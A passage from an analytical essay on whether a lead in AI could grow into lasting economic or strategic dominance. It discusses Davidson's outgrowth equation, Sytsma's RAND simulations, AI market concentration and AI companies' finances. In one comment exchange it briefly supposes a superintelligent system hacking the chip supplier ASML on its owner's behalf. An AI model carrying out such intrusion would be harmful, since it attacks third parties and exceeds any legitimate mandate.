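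The lag between countries has been longer. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. More recent scores fit this pattern. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored about the same as Gemini 3 Pro had six months earlier.

If capability doubles about every four months, a lead of seven weeks to seven months makes the leader 1.3 to 3.4 times as capable as its rivals. That is commercially valuable, but it is hard to see how anyone could use it to take over the world. A lead of the same length would become dangerous only if the leader's progress sped up greatly and its rivals' did not.

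### Models that outsiders can't test

Public rankings normally date a model from its release, but its developer may have been using it for months by then. Some systems have no public score. Epoch AI's table, for instance, lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and gives no result for it.

Suppose the leader keeps each model to itself for five months and the follower releases its own after one. If the follower appears four months behind in the rankings, it is really eight months behind. With capability doubling every four months, the leader is then ahead by a factor of 4, not 2. The rankings would show the true lag if both companies waited equally long, and would overstate it if the follower waited longer.

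A company might delay a release to test for safety, or because the model is too expensive to serve to the public. It might also withhold a model that speeds up AI research, because the model is worth more while competitors don't have it, and they can't distill a model they can't query. This would both hide the lead and help preserve it. Kokotajlo predicted in a 2019 essay that the leading companies would "go quiet" early in the transition. If they do, the rankings will be least reliable during that period, when the size of the lead matters most.

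A company that keeps its best model secret gives up sales revenue that it could spend on the next one. KatjaGrace doubts that companies will agonise over whether to sell, since one option will probably be obviously better in the circumstances. She gives the example of a lone inventor of writing, who would have been foolish to hoard it in the hope of seizing power. But a system that does research could be very useful to its owner even if nobody else had one, unlike writing, which is of limited use to someone who has nobody to write to.

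## When a lead grows into economic dominance

A six-month lead in AI gives a developer only a temporary advantage, unless it can use that time to gain a more lasting one. Economic growth might provide one. If a technical lead makes the leader's economy the largest, and larger economies then grow faster because of their size, the leader could end up with most of the world's income long after its rivals had matched its AI. Tom Davidson has examined this possibility with a single equation, and the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma with a simulation. Both write mainly about countries, so their results apply to AI companies only indirectly.

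### How one country could outgrow the others

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers whether the country leading in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. His conclusions are tentative, and he sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

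Ordinary growth doesn't turn a lead into economic dominance. If two economies have sizes of 60 and 40 and both grow by 3% a year, they reach about 146 and 97 after 30 years, and the larger one still has 60% of the total.

At present an economy can't quickly turn its output into more workers. Davidson thinks general AI, together with robots that automate physical work, would change this. The economy could then spend its output on chips and robots, which would produce more output to spend. Something similar may have happened in the distant past. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, observed that over the last 10,000 years rising output increased labour, capital and technology, and growth sped up a great deal. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect general AI to speed growth up much.

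His equation for an economy in which this loop operates is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is the number of years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times the economy's current size, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. With k at 0.0005, the economy of 60 starts out growing at 3% a year and the economy of 40 at 2%.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
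|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | about 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Four months later, the formula gives the larger economy an infinite size, which is impossible. Davidson expects growth to stop at some technological limit, and the formula is only a guide to what happens before then.

The smaller economy in this example is always 16 years and 8 months behind the larger one, even as the gap in size grows rapidly. In a footnote to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson estimates how fast growth has to become for the leader to dominate. An economy that is 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3%. If output eventually doubles every two years, the same 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader 128 times as large as its rival.

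The equation makes the growth rate exactly proportional to size. This is a strong assumption, but the argument doesn't depend on it. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* notes that growth still runs away if the growth rate rises less than proportionally with size, and estimates that since 10,000 BCE the growth rate of world output has been roughly proportional to output to the power of 0.55. With that exponent and the same 3% start, the two economies would be about 250 and 113 in year 33, and the larger one wouldn't run away until around year 60.

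### Trade and supply chains

World history doesn't show that larger countries grow faster, however, because countries trade with one another. Davidson accepts that the relevant unit is therefore the trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading with the rest of the world, the countries that produce the other 75% could still trade among themselves, and by the same equation they would grow faster than it did. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

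He thinks it plausible that the United States could reach that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now 1 to 3, and an eightfold rise would make it 8 to 3, or a little over 70% of the world total. A similar rise would give China about two-thirds. The comparison is weak because Britain took four centuries and still produced only 8% of the world's output, which is little evidence of whether a country that already produces a quarter could take most of the rest. An alliance is a better candidate, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half.

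A bloc with more than half of world output would still depend on outsiders for some essential goods, such as semiconductors, whose production is split among several countries. Without the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third. Even then, the leader would keep its majority, so it could use the threat of ending trade to bargain. It could also end trade gradually enough that its output never fell.

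The setback from separation gets shorter as growth accelerates. In the worked example, an economy that fell from 60 to 20 at the start would need almost 67 years to recover, while one that later fell from 6,000 to 2,000 would need eight months. Davidson is probably right that a determined government might accept an eight-month setback.

But he assumes that both sides lose the same proportion. If the leader loses two-thirds of its 60 and the others lose only half of their 40, both are left with 20 and the leader has lost its majority. A leader that relies on a few foreign suppliers could easily lose a larger proportion than its suppliers do.

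### Copying, and who would prevent it

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Copying helped Japan and China to grow much faster than the United States while they were catching up. To prevent such copying, the leader's government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales abroad. This would make the country poorer at first in return for a larger share of world output later. Its companies would compete to make those sales anyway, and many Americans would object to excluding friendly democracies.

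General AI might also spread production around the world. It supplies a huge amount of thinking, but production also needs factories, machinery, raw materials and workers, which are mostly outside the United States. An American system might show German workers how to build robots in German factories. If several AI companies competed for this business, the German firms might keep most of the gains. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany too.

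Davidson describes two situations in which a leader might make the effort to block all this. In one, a small group seizes power in the leading country and uses obedient AI systems to run its government and much of its economy. In the other, a democratic alliance tries to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending current export controls on AI chips. He considers the alliance more likely.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who thinks copying would be too slow to matter, wasn't reassured by the German factories. In the comments on Davidson's essay, he compared them to the mines, plantations and railways that European colonisers built in Africa, America and India. Davidson called the analogy chilling, but replied that a government can tax whatever happens in its territory. Kokotajlo also argued that even a country as small as Israel could outgrow the world if it had a six-month lead in an intelligence explosion.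 He withdrew one version of the example, in which Israel had 5% of the world's compute and the United States had more than ten times as much, because the United States would soon catch up.

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree partly about how quickly robots could build more robots. Kokotajlo expects the leader to have more than half of the useful physical capital before rivals get similar AI. Davidson thinks physical growth might take many years after the software explosion ends, which would give rivals time to catch up. There is almost no evidence about this, since nobody has built a factory that reproduces itself.

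### Setting a precedent

If 51 people out of 100, each with an equal share of the economy, can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. After seven rounds, only two people would be left in the bloc. Anyone who foresaw this might prefer a rule that no group outgrows the rest, because they could be excluded in a later round. Bostrom's conspirators have to fear one another for the same reason.

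Davidson doubts that this would hold a bloc back. Its members might take the risk, as people who stage coups do, or find a way for AI to enforce a promise never to split again. He finds two other answers more convincing. A shared ideology such as democracy might unite the bloc in a way that no smaller group within it could repeat, and a single country has a government that can stop part of its economy from breaking away. One reader of the essay wondered where a government would get the power to do that if most of its citizens had become poor compared with the owners of AI.

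### Resources in space

A country could also grow by taking resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have far more energy than all its rivals combined.

Claiming resources in space might not make a leader more dominant than it already was. If other countries anticipated the race, a country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the solar system's resources. Davidson thinks a winner-takes-all race in space is plausible but leaves the matter open. But even a proportional division could make a temporary lead permanent. A country that has 90% of world output because of better technology would lose that advantage once every country reached the limits of technology. If it had claimed 90% of the solar system's resources by then, it would keep them.

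In an exchange that Davidson posted under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, disputed that a much larger economy gives a country control over others. The American economy is 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, but the United States can't dominate either country because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this, but replied that a country which controlled nearly everything in space would still control the long-run future, and that a very large technical lead would probably let it disarm its rivals eventually. Until then, even a country with 90% of the world's income might be unable to control a nuclear-armed country such as North Korea.

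### Whether one company could do it

In an appendix, Davidson asks whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its research first and then buying most of the world's AI compute. That would give it nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, since AI would by then do far more thinking than people. It would then need to gain more than half of the world's physical capital before a rival caught up.

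He puts the existing stock of productive capital at about $400 trillion, four times annual world output, so the company couldn't buy it all. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months left. If that capital doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion. If doubling takes a year, which was Davidson's estimate for the period just after general AI, it grows to less than $2 trillion.

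After a reader questioned this starting point, Davidson decided that the clock should start when the software explosion ends, because the company would have much better AI by then and more time to experiment with robots. That made the scenario more plausible to him, though he would still bet against it. He thought $1 trillion was too high and nine months was generous, and suggested a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and a doubling time that starts at about a month and gets shorter. To grow from $250 billion to $400 trillion in six months, the company's capital would have to double about every 17 days on average.

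Other firms could also hold out for a share of the profits. ASML might reject poor terms from the leader, wait six months and deal with the follower instead. Kokotajlo replied that a superintelligent system could hack ASML, help the leader buy it or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, since some of ASML's knowledge exists only in people's heads or on machines that aren't connected to the internet. He also thought that starting again with the suppliers would take many months, which is too long for a company with a six-month lead.

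A company has one advantage over a country because it can refuse sales that help its rivals, whereas a country's firms compete to make them. But the company's government would have strong reasons to intervene, because so much industrial capacity could easily become military power.

### RAND's model

Davidson's equation describes each economy with a single number. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) instead treats the quality of a bloc's AI, how widely the bloc uses it, and the hardware it runs on as separate factors. It examines when an early lead fades and when it reinforces itself.

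In the model, there are two blocs, a leader and a follower, and AI can replace human labour completely. It tracks the gaps between the blocs in technology quality (T), deployment (D) and hardware (H). A fourth quantity, G, is the income gap. All four are natural logarithms of ratios, so 0 means the blocs are equal and 4.6 means the leader has a hundred times as much. Each equation gives the yearly change in one gap.

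- Technology: φ + λ₁T + β × min(D, H)
- Deployment: ξ + ρT + λ₂D − τ × max(D − H, 0)
- Hardware: ψ + μG + λ₃H

The symbols φ, ξ and ψ stand for the leader's head start, which lasts 3 to 24 months and then fades. Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks on its own. A negative λ means the gap closes as the follower catches up, and at −0.14 it halves about every five years. A positive λ₁ means the technology gap widens on its own because better AI helps build still better AI.

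The other terms link the gaps to one another. The leader learns how to improve AI by using it widely (β), better AI encourages wider use (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). The leader can learn only from systems it has the hardware to run, so the technology equation contains the smaller of D and H. If deployment gets ahead of hardware, the τ term pulls it back.

Income depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. When investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful, G equals T + D. When investment responds slowly, the income gap takes longer to reach its full size.

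### Three ways for the gap to widen

Once the head start has faded, the gaps either shrink towards zero or keep growing. With plentiful hardware, they shrink if two conditions hold:

λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βρ

Self-improving technology is the simplest way to violate these conditions. Sytsma assumes that λ₂ is always negative, so if λ₁ is positive, their product is negative and can't exceed βρ. Any positive λ₁, however small, therefore makes the gap grow.

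The gap can also grow through what Sytsma calls a development flywheel, in which use improves the technology and better technology increases use. The strengths of these two effects are β and ρ, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the rates at which the technology and deployment gaps would change without them. Even if both gaps would close by themselves, the leader's advantage grows when βρ is greater than λ₁λ₂. For example, if λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, their product is 0.04. The advantage then fades if β and ρ are both 0.1, since βρ is 0.01, but grows if they are both 0.9, since βρ is 0.81. Sytsma uses the second case to show that a large income gap doesn't require an intelligence explosion.

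When hardware is scarce, the leader can still pull ahead by reinvesting its income in more of it. The extra hardware allows more deployment, which improves the technology and raises income again. If investment responds quickly, the main condition for the gap to shrink becomes

λ₁(λ₃ + μ) > βμ

With λ₁ at −0.15, λ₃ at −0.25 and μ at 0.05, the left side is 0.03. If the learning rate β is 0.5, the right side is 0.025 and the gap closes. If β is 0.7, the right side is 0.035 and the gap grows. A shortage of hardware can therefore slow the leader at first and later protect it from a poorer rival that can't afford as much.

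### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the right values for most of these symbols, so Sytsma ran the model about 4,000 times, each time drawing them at random from wide ranges and simulating 20 years. He counted a hundredfold income gap as extreme dominance. To open that gap within 20 years, starting from equality, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

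| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap grows, but stays under 100 times | Gap reaches 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

Across all head starts, the gap closed in 20–24% of runs and reached a hundredfold in 39–62%. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the gap closed. The conditions for stability imply this, since they don't include the head start.

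Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) included self-improving technology. They took about ten years on average. Another 80 depended on hardware reinvestment. Only 2 depended on the flywheel alone, because a leader that deploys AI very widely usually runs short of hardware.

In the remaining runs, about 28% of the total, the gap was growing but hadn't reached a hundredfold. After 20 years, the leader was on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower. Sytsma counts these runs as cases of decisive economic advantage because the feedback favors the leader. But a 30% difference isn't dominance in any ordinary sense, and the follower would have had 20 years to change something.

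### How the assumed ranges drive the results

Sytsma drew λ₁ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50. Values above zero produce an intelligence explosion, and they make up five-eighths of that range, so an explosion was built into about 62% of the runs. On that basis, roughly 78% of the 2,500 or so runs with self-improving technology reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only about 5% of the other 1,500.

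The gap never closes when λ₁ is positive, so all the runs in which it closed must be among those 1,500. It therefore closed in more than half of them. In this model, early leads usually fade if AI doesn't speed up its own improvement.

The headline result depends heavily on expectations about λ₁. If only 20% of the runs had self-improving technology, and the results within each group stayed the same, a hundredfold gap would appear in about 20% of all runs instead of 51%. The 51% therefore mostly reflects a guess about whether AI research feeds on itself strongly enough to make technology self-improving, which is still uncertain.

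The upper limit of 0.50 is also a rough guess. Sytsma starts with software that doubles in efficiency every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. He assumes that automated research would make progress four times as fast, which adds three times the original rate. He also assumes that half of software progress matters for the economy, and that the leader keeps a quarter of its extra speed after rivals copy its advances. Multiplying 1.4 by 3, 0.5 and 0.25 gives about 0.53, which he rounds down. If the leader kept only an eighth of its extra speed, the limit would be about 0.26.

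He also seems to misuse the result. The calculation gives how fast the technology gap widens, but the model multiplies that speed by the size of the gap. The two speeds are the same only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Beyond that point, the model makes the gap widen faster and faster.

Such feedback can turn a small lead into a very large one within 20 years. With λ₁ at 0.5, a 5% lead in technology becomes a hundredfold lead in about nine years even if nothing else helps, and with λ₁ at 0.25 this takes about 18 years. The model has no ceiling on this process, whereas Davidson and Houlden's software explosion slows as it approaches its ceiling. Sytsma acknowledges that if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, fewer runs would diverge and the gaps would stop growing at some very large size.

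The ranges for β and ρ, from 0 to 1, are not based on data, as Sytsma admits, and they favor the leader. If each takes its average value of 0.5, βρ is 0.25, while λ₁λ₂ is at most about 0.11 when λ₁ and λ₂ are both negative. With plentiful hardware, an average run would therefore diverge even without self-improving technology. Scarce hardware is probably the main reason so many of the 1,500 runs converge.

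Sytsma tested other assumptions, such as capital's share of income and the choice of a hundredfold threshold, and found that they made little difference. He says that the simulations aren't a forecast. They show that an early lead can grow in several ways, but not how likely that is.

### Trying to stop it

Sytsma next took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap and let the follower respond once the leader became five times as rich. He tried two policy packages. Denial restricts the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure. Containment uses technical standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to limit how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI. The table shows how often each prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

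| Policy | With self-improving technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 10% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 15% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

Denial works much better against leads that depend on hardware and deployment than against leads that depend on self-improving technology. Where strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it still delayed the gap by about seven years in runs without self-improving technology, compared with a little over one year in runs that included it. However, the results without self-improving technology come from only about 80 runs.

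Denial does poorly against self-improving technology partly because Sytsma assumes it has little effect. Medium denial lowers λ₁ by only 0.04 and strong denial by 0.06, while the positive values of λ₁ go up to 0.50. Cuts of that size would push 8% and 12% of the positive draws below zero, close to the 6% and 12% of cases in which denial worked. A policy that stopped a rival's research from feeding on itself would do much better in this model, though it isn't clear what such a policy would be.

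Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-improving technology, where strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if it began early but quickly lost its effect as the gap grew. It fits the other runs less well. In those, switching from weak to strong denial without changing when it began raised the success rate from 30% to 93%, and strong denial worked almost equally well over a range of early starting points.

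### A rich country and a rich company

In Sytsma's model, the follower can't form an alliance, which is how Davidson's smaller countries would avoid falling behind, and the two blocs don't trade goods or services with each other. Apart from the policies in the intervention test, no government reacts to the growing gap. The model also assumes that AI systems do what their operators intend, but a leader that rushed ahead and lost control of its systems might also lose its economic advantage.

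Sytsma says explicitly that decisive economic advantage doesn't imply the power to coerce anyone. It also doesn't imply that any company is dominant, because his blocs contain no individual firms and he assumes competitive markets where nobody can set prices. The income gap is between the blocs' total incomes, including wages, rents, taxes and the profits of every business.

A company can grow rich without increasing its home country's share of the world economy. If an American company owned the robots in a German factory, their production would count towards German GDP, and Germany could tax it, but the company might keep most of the profit. Conversely, a bloc could become a hundred times as rich as its rival while a dozen AI companies inside it competed so hard that none of them made much money.

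## Who keeps the money that AI makes

An AI supplier can create enormous value and keep very little of it. Suppose an AI system drafts a contract worth $100 to a customer, and each draft costs the supplier $2 to produce. The draft creates $98 of value, and the price determines how the customer and the supplier divide it.

| Who else can write the draft | Price | Supplier keeps | Customer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
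| Nobody | Just under $100 | Almost $98 | Almost nothing |
| A rival whose older system costs $5 to run | Just under $5 | Almost $3 | About $95 |
| A rival whose system also costs $2 to run | About $2 | Almost nothing | About $98 |

A sole supplier can charge almost $100 because the customer's only alternative is to go without. If two suppliers have equally good systems, they undercut each other to win customers until the price is close to $2, which economists call Bertrand competition. An older system that needs $5 of computing for the same draft also limits the price, since its owner can profit at any price above $5.

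If the older system writes worse contracts, the leader can charge a bit more. Suppose the older system's draft is worth $80 to the customer and sells for $5. Buying it leaves the customer $75 better off, so the leader can charge just under $25 for its own $100 draft and still offer the better deal. The leader earns money for whatever it does better or more cheaply than the next supplier, and it can charge close to the full $100 only for work that no rival can do yet. When rivals are a few months behind, each such monopoly lasts a few months.

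Even a monopolist rarely gets all the gain from what it sells, because customers differ and don't reveal what they would pay. Suppose a draft costs $2 to produce, customers' valuations range evenly from $0 to $100, and the supplier has to set a single price. At the most profitable price, $51, the supplier collects half of the possible gain and its customers get a quarter. The remaining quarter is lost because people who value a draft at between $2 and $51 don't buy one.

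### Reasons to expect one dominant supplier

The $2 covers only the cost of running the system. Suppose the system cost $9 billion to develop, and customers want 4 billion drafts at about $5 each before it becomes obsolete. A single supplier makes $3 on each draft, or $12 billion in total, which more than recovers the development cost. Two suppliers that split the market equally would make only $6 billion each, too little to recover that cost even without a price war, so one of them would probably give up. A market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several is a natural monopoly. But the survivor would still have to charge less than $5 while the older system was available.

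*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) argues that these economies of scale may concentrate the market for the most capable models. Their earlier *Market concentration implications of foundation models* adds that one company can build several models for different uses more cheaply than several companies can, and that talent, data and computing power are all scarce. Chips are the clearest example of this scarcity. Korinek and Vipra cite a 2024 estimate that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips, so a developer that secures a large supply may leave its rivals short.

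Their account of the market shows how quickly it can change. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models, had 69% of spending on generative AI. By September 2024, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. High fixed costs hadn't kept rivals out, because investors covered them. Entering the market may get harder, since Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026 and few companies can raise that much.

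Data from customers' use could also favour the leader. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates this "data flywheel" at different strengths to find where a market with several competitors tips into a monopoly. The simulation can't show how close the real market is to that point.

The evidence on customer lock-in is mixed. Anthropic reported that customers who had spent $100 with it a year earlier were now spending about $900, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). That could mean they were stuck with Claude or that Claude had become much more useful. But according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, and the company warned investors that many of its largest clients had no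 long-term contract and could stop spending. One of its largest customers, Meta, has been trying to use Claude less as it develops its own AI.

Spending can move quickly too. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. According to data cited that month, it already accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by the payments company Ramp, compared with about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. At present, a customer that switches mostly loses some prompts and software built around the model. Switching costs may grow if AI systems learn on the job, because a firm that changed supplier would also lose what its AI had learned.

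### If the developer stopped selling

A developer could try to escape price competition by keeping its best AI to itself and using it to compete in every industry. Christian Catalini, a research scientist at MIT's business school, discusses an extreme version of this strategy in a guest essay for the newsletter Forward Future. He reports that, according to the investor Gavin Baker, Dario Amodei claimed Anthropic might one day be powerful enough to become the only private company left in the world. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, flatly denied it, while Amodei's response didn't directly address it. This is hearsay about one company, but the idea that a developer could take over most of the world's income depends heavily on a strategy like this.

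An AI developer might not make more money by competing with its customers than by selling AI to them. Suppose a law firm charges $100 for a contract. Of this, $60 pays for drafting that AI can do for $2, and $40 pays for finding clients, advising them and carrying the liability. A developer with no rivals could sell its AI to law firms for almost $60 a contract and make almost $58. If it opened its own law firm to compete with them, and did the other work as efficiently as they do, it would spend $42 on each contract and sell it for $100. Its profit would be $58, almost the same as from selling the AI.

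Economists call this the single-monopoly-profit argument, and it has important exceptions. The AI might also do the other $40 of work more cheaply. Law firms might hide how much the drafting is worth to them, which would prevent the developer from charging the full $60. Selling access also makes distillation possible. If any of these effects is large, competing directly could be worth more than selling access.

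However, the developer would have to beat every existing firm using the second-best AI. If Anthropic stopped selling Claude, OpenAI and Google would supply its former customers. Withholding the best system can therefore work only where the next best is much worse, and only until rivals catch up.

Management is another obstacle. Every large company has to spend time passing information between people and getting them to pursue the same goals, which is one reason a single giant firm doesn't already employ everyone. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, model what AI might do to this limit. They distinguish competence, meaning skill at tasks, from coordination, meaning how well workers combine their efforts. In their worked example, output per worker is highest when the number of workers is

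1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

where c is the average level of coordination. At 0.75, their figure for ordinary workers, the best size is 6. It rises to about 57 at 0.97 and 174 at 0.99, and has no limit once c reaches 1. Competence doesn't appear in the formula. AI that is far better at law, coding and chemistry would make every firm more productive, but wouldn't by itself make the best size of firm any larger.

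AI might eventually coordinate much better than people, because copies of one model can share their complete working notes and have no careers of their own to advance. Imas and colleagues, who all work at Google DeepMind, find that a single giant AI firm would then serve any market large enough to absorb its output, though firms employing people could survive in smaller ones. Present systems are far from this. In studies they cite, teams of AI agents fail on 41–87% of tasks in standard tests, and adding agents reduces performance on step-by-step planning by 39–70%.

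Even the giant firm in their model doesn't keep the money. They assume that new firms can enter and that every active firm only breaks even, so the gains from the giant firm's size go to customers and workers. They also assume that any firm can rent the same AI at the same cost. Their result shows how production could become concentrated, but a developer would also need exclusive access to the AI to turn that concentration into lasting profit.

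The developer would also need enormous capital. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, and its stock-market flotation in November raised about $120 billion more. Together, these amounts are roughly 0.06% of the $400 trillion that Davidson gives for the world's productive capital. Paying with its own shares wouldn't help much, since the company was worth about 0.4% of that $400 trillion at the flotation. A developer could concentrate on industries that need little equipment, such as software or consulting, but the one-company idea includes mines, hospitals and farms. It would have to rent or build most of these while its lead lasted.

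Customers also fight back when a supplier starts competing with them. Catalini gives the example of the Pennsylvania Railroad, the world's largest freight carrier in 1876. When a carrier affiliated with it moved into oil refining, Standard Oil, which supplied most of the railroad's oil traffic, took its freight to rival lines. The railroad started a ruinous price war to attract other shippers, a strike emptied its treasury the next year, and Standard Oil bought the affiliate's assets. Catalini expects a similar conflict as AI companies expand into finance, health, law, design and accounting, because each new business gives their customers a reason to switch to open-weight models.

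Finally, many industries require a licence, a named person who is liable, or both, and governments can refuse to let one company into all of them. More limited expansion is much easier to imagine, and it could still make a company very powerful. *AI monopolies*, published in Economic Policy, reports Korinek and Vipra's concern that AI companies will have growing incentives to merge with suppliers of chips and data and with makers of consumer products.

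### Competition and the history of innovation

The price of processing a given amount of text with AI fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in autumn 2026, according to Morningstar figures in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. Some of the drop reflects cheaper computing and better software, so lower prices don't always mean lower profit on each sale. But without competition, suppliers could have kept more of those savings.

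Open-weight models cap prices even if no other company wants to compete. In the contract example, a free model that costs $5 to run limits the leader's price just as a rival company would, without the risk that the rival goes bankrupt or agrees to raise prices.

On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled over half of text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Developers apparently send much of their routine work to cheap models and pay much more for work that those models can't do well. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, which fits the idea that its high prices depend on staying ahead.

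The historical record suggests that innovators usually keep little of the gains from their innovations. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators outside farming captured about 2.2% of the total gains from innovation after the Second World War. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* explains that they start with a share of about 7%, which shrinks as others copy the innovation. For example, if the benefits last forever, people discount the future at 9% a year, and the innovator's profits fall by 20% a year, an initial share of 7% works out to 2.2% of the total gains.

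Railways fit this pattern. Catalini cites estimates that American railways in 1890 earned their investors 3.5% a year but brought society as a whole 48%. After the financial panic of 1893, more than 100 railway companies went into receivership, but their tracks stayed in use. The retailer Sears built a mail-order business on the network, and its sales grew from $750,000 in 1895 to $50 million in 1907. Smith makes a related point about early leaders, citing Yahoo, BlackBerry and Nokia, which all lost their markets to others.

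These precedents have limits. Nordhaus's figure is an average, and some innovators kept a far larger share. Catalini's story ends with Standard Oil, a notorious monopoly, collecting the money the railway had hoped to make. And a small share of the gains from AI could still be a fortune. If AI added $20 trillion a year to the value of world output, 2.2% would be $440 billion a year. A single company that earned all of that would be the most profitable in the world by a wide margin, but almost 98% of the gain would still go to everyone else.

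### Scarce complements

Some of the money that AI companies don't keep will go to the owners of whatever AI needs but can't easily supply, rather than to customers. Computer chips are an example today, and energy, land and human services might be later.

The economist William Baumol noticed that sectors with slow productivity growth tend to take a rising share of spending. A string quartet needs four players, as it did two centuries ago, and they have to earn enough not to take other jobs. As factories become more productive and wages rise, concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. If AI makes legal drafting almost free, people may spend less of their income on drafting and more on houses, childcare and restaurant meals.

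The economist Charles Jones describes production as a chain that is only as strong as its weak links. Imas and colleagues borrow this idea for their measure of competence. In their example, a worker who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has an overall competence of 1.8, because the job needs both. Raising the coding score to 900 would increase overall competence only to just under 2.

Weak links can reduce the income of whoever supplies the strong ones. Suppose AI's work and everything else (land, energy, human care) each start with half of all income, and only the amount of AI's work grows. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two, as it does with labour and compute in AI research.

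| Amount of AI's work | Total output at elasticity 0.5 | AI's share of income | Total output at elasticity 2 | AI's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 9% | 4.3 | 76% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1% | 30 | 91% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in AI's work doubles output, but almost all the income goes to the owners of the other inputs, and AI's suppliers earn 96% less in total than before. At an elasticity of 2, AI can replace most of the other inputs, and its suppliers get nearly all the income.

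Which column is closer to the truth probably depends on what robots can do. An AI that only thinks will need people and machines to do physical work. If robots can build power stations, houses and more robots, energy and construction will be much less scarce. Land in central London would still be scarce, as would anything people value because a person does it. An AI developer could buy land, but so could anyone else, and current owners would expect a good price.

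### What the accounts show

Nvidia currently keeps far more of the money from AI than the companies that use its chips do. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, it made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, according to Tom's Hardware (*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). That profit was almost four times Anthropic's revenue from July to September, which was $17 billion.

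Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter. Over the first nine months of 2026, it had sales of about $33 billion and an operating loss of about $1.3 billion. So one of the world's most successful AI developers is so far keeping none of its revenue as profit.

This is a harsh way to judge a company that spends heavily on its next models, and other measures look better. Of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of the year, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge. The company had raised money through notes that can turn into shares, and accounting rules treat a rise in their value as a loss. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the company profitable because its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the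 same six months. An investor report from PitchBook (2026) estimates a gross margin of about 44% in the second quarter, meaning that serving customers cost about 56 cents per dollar of sales.

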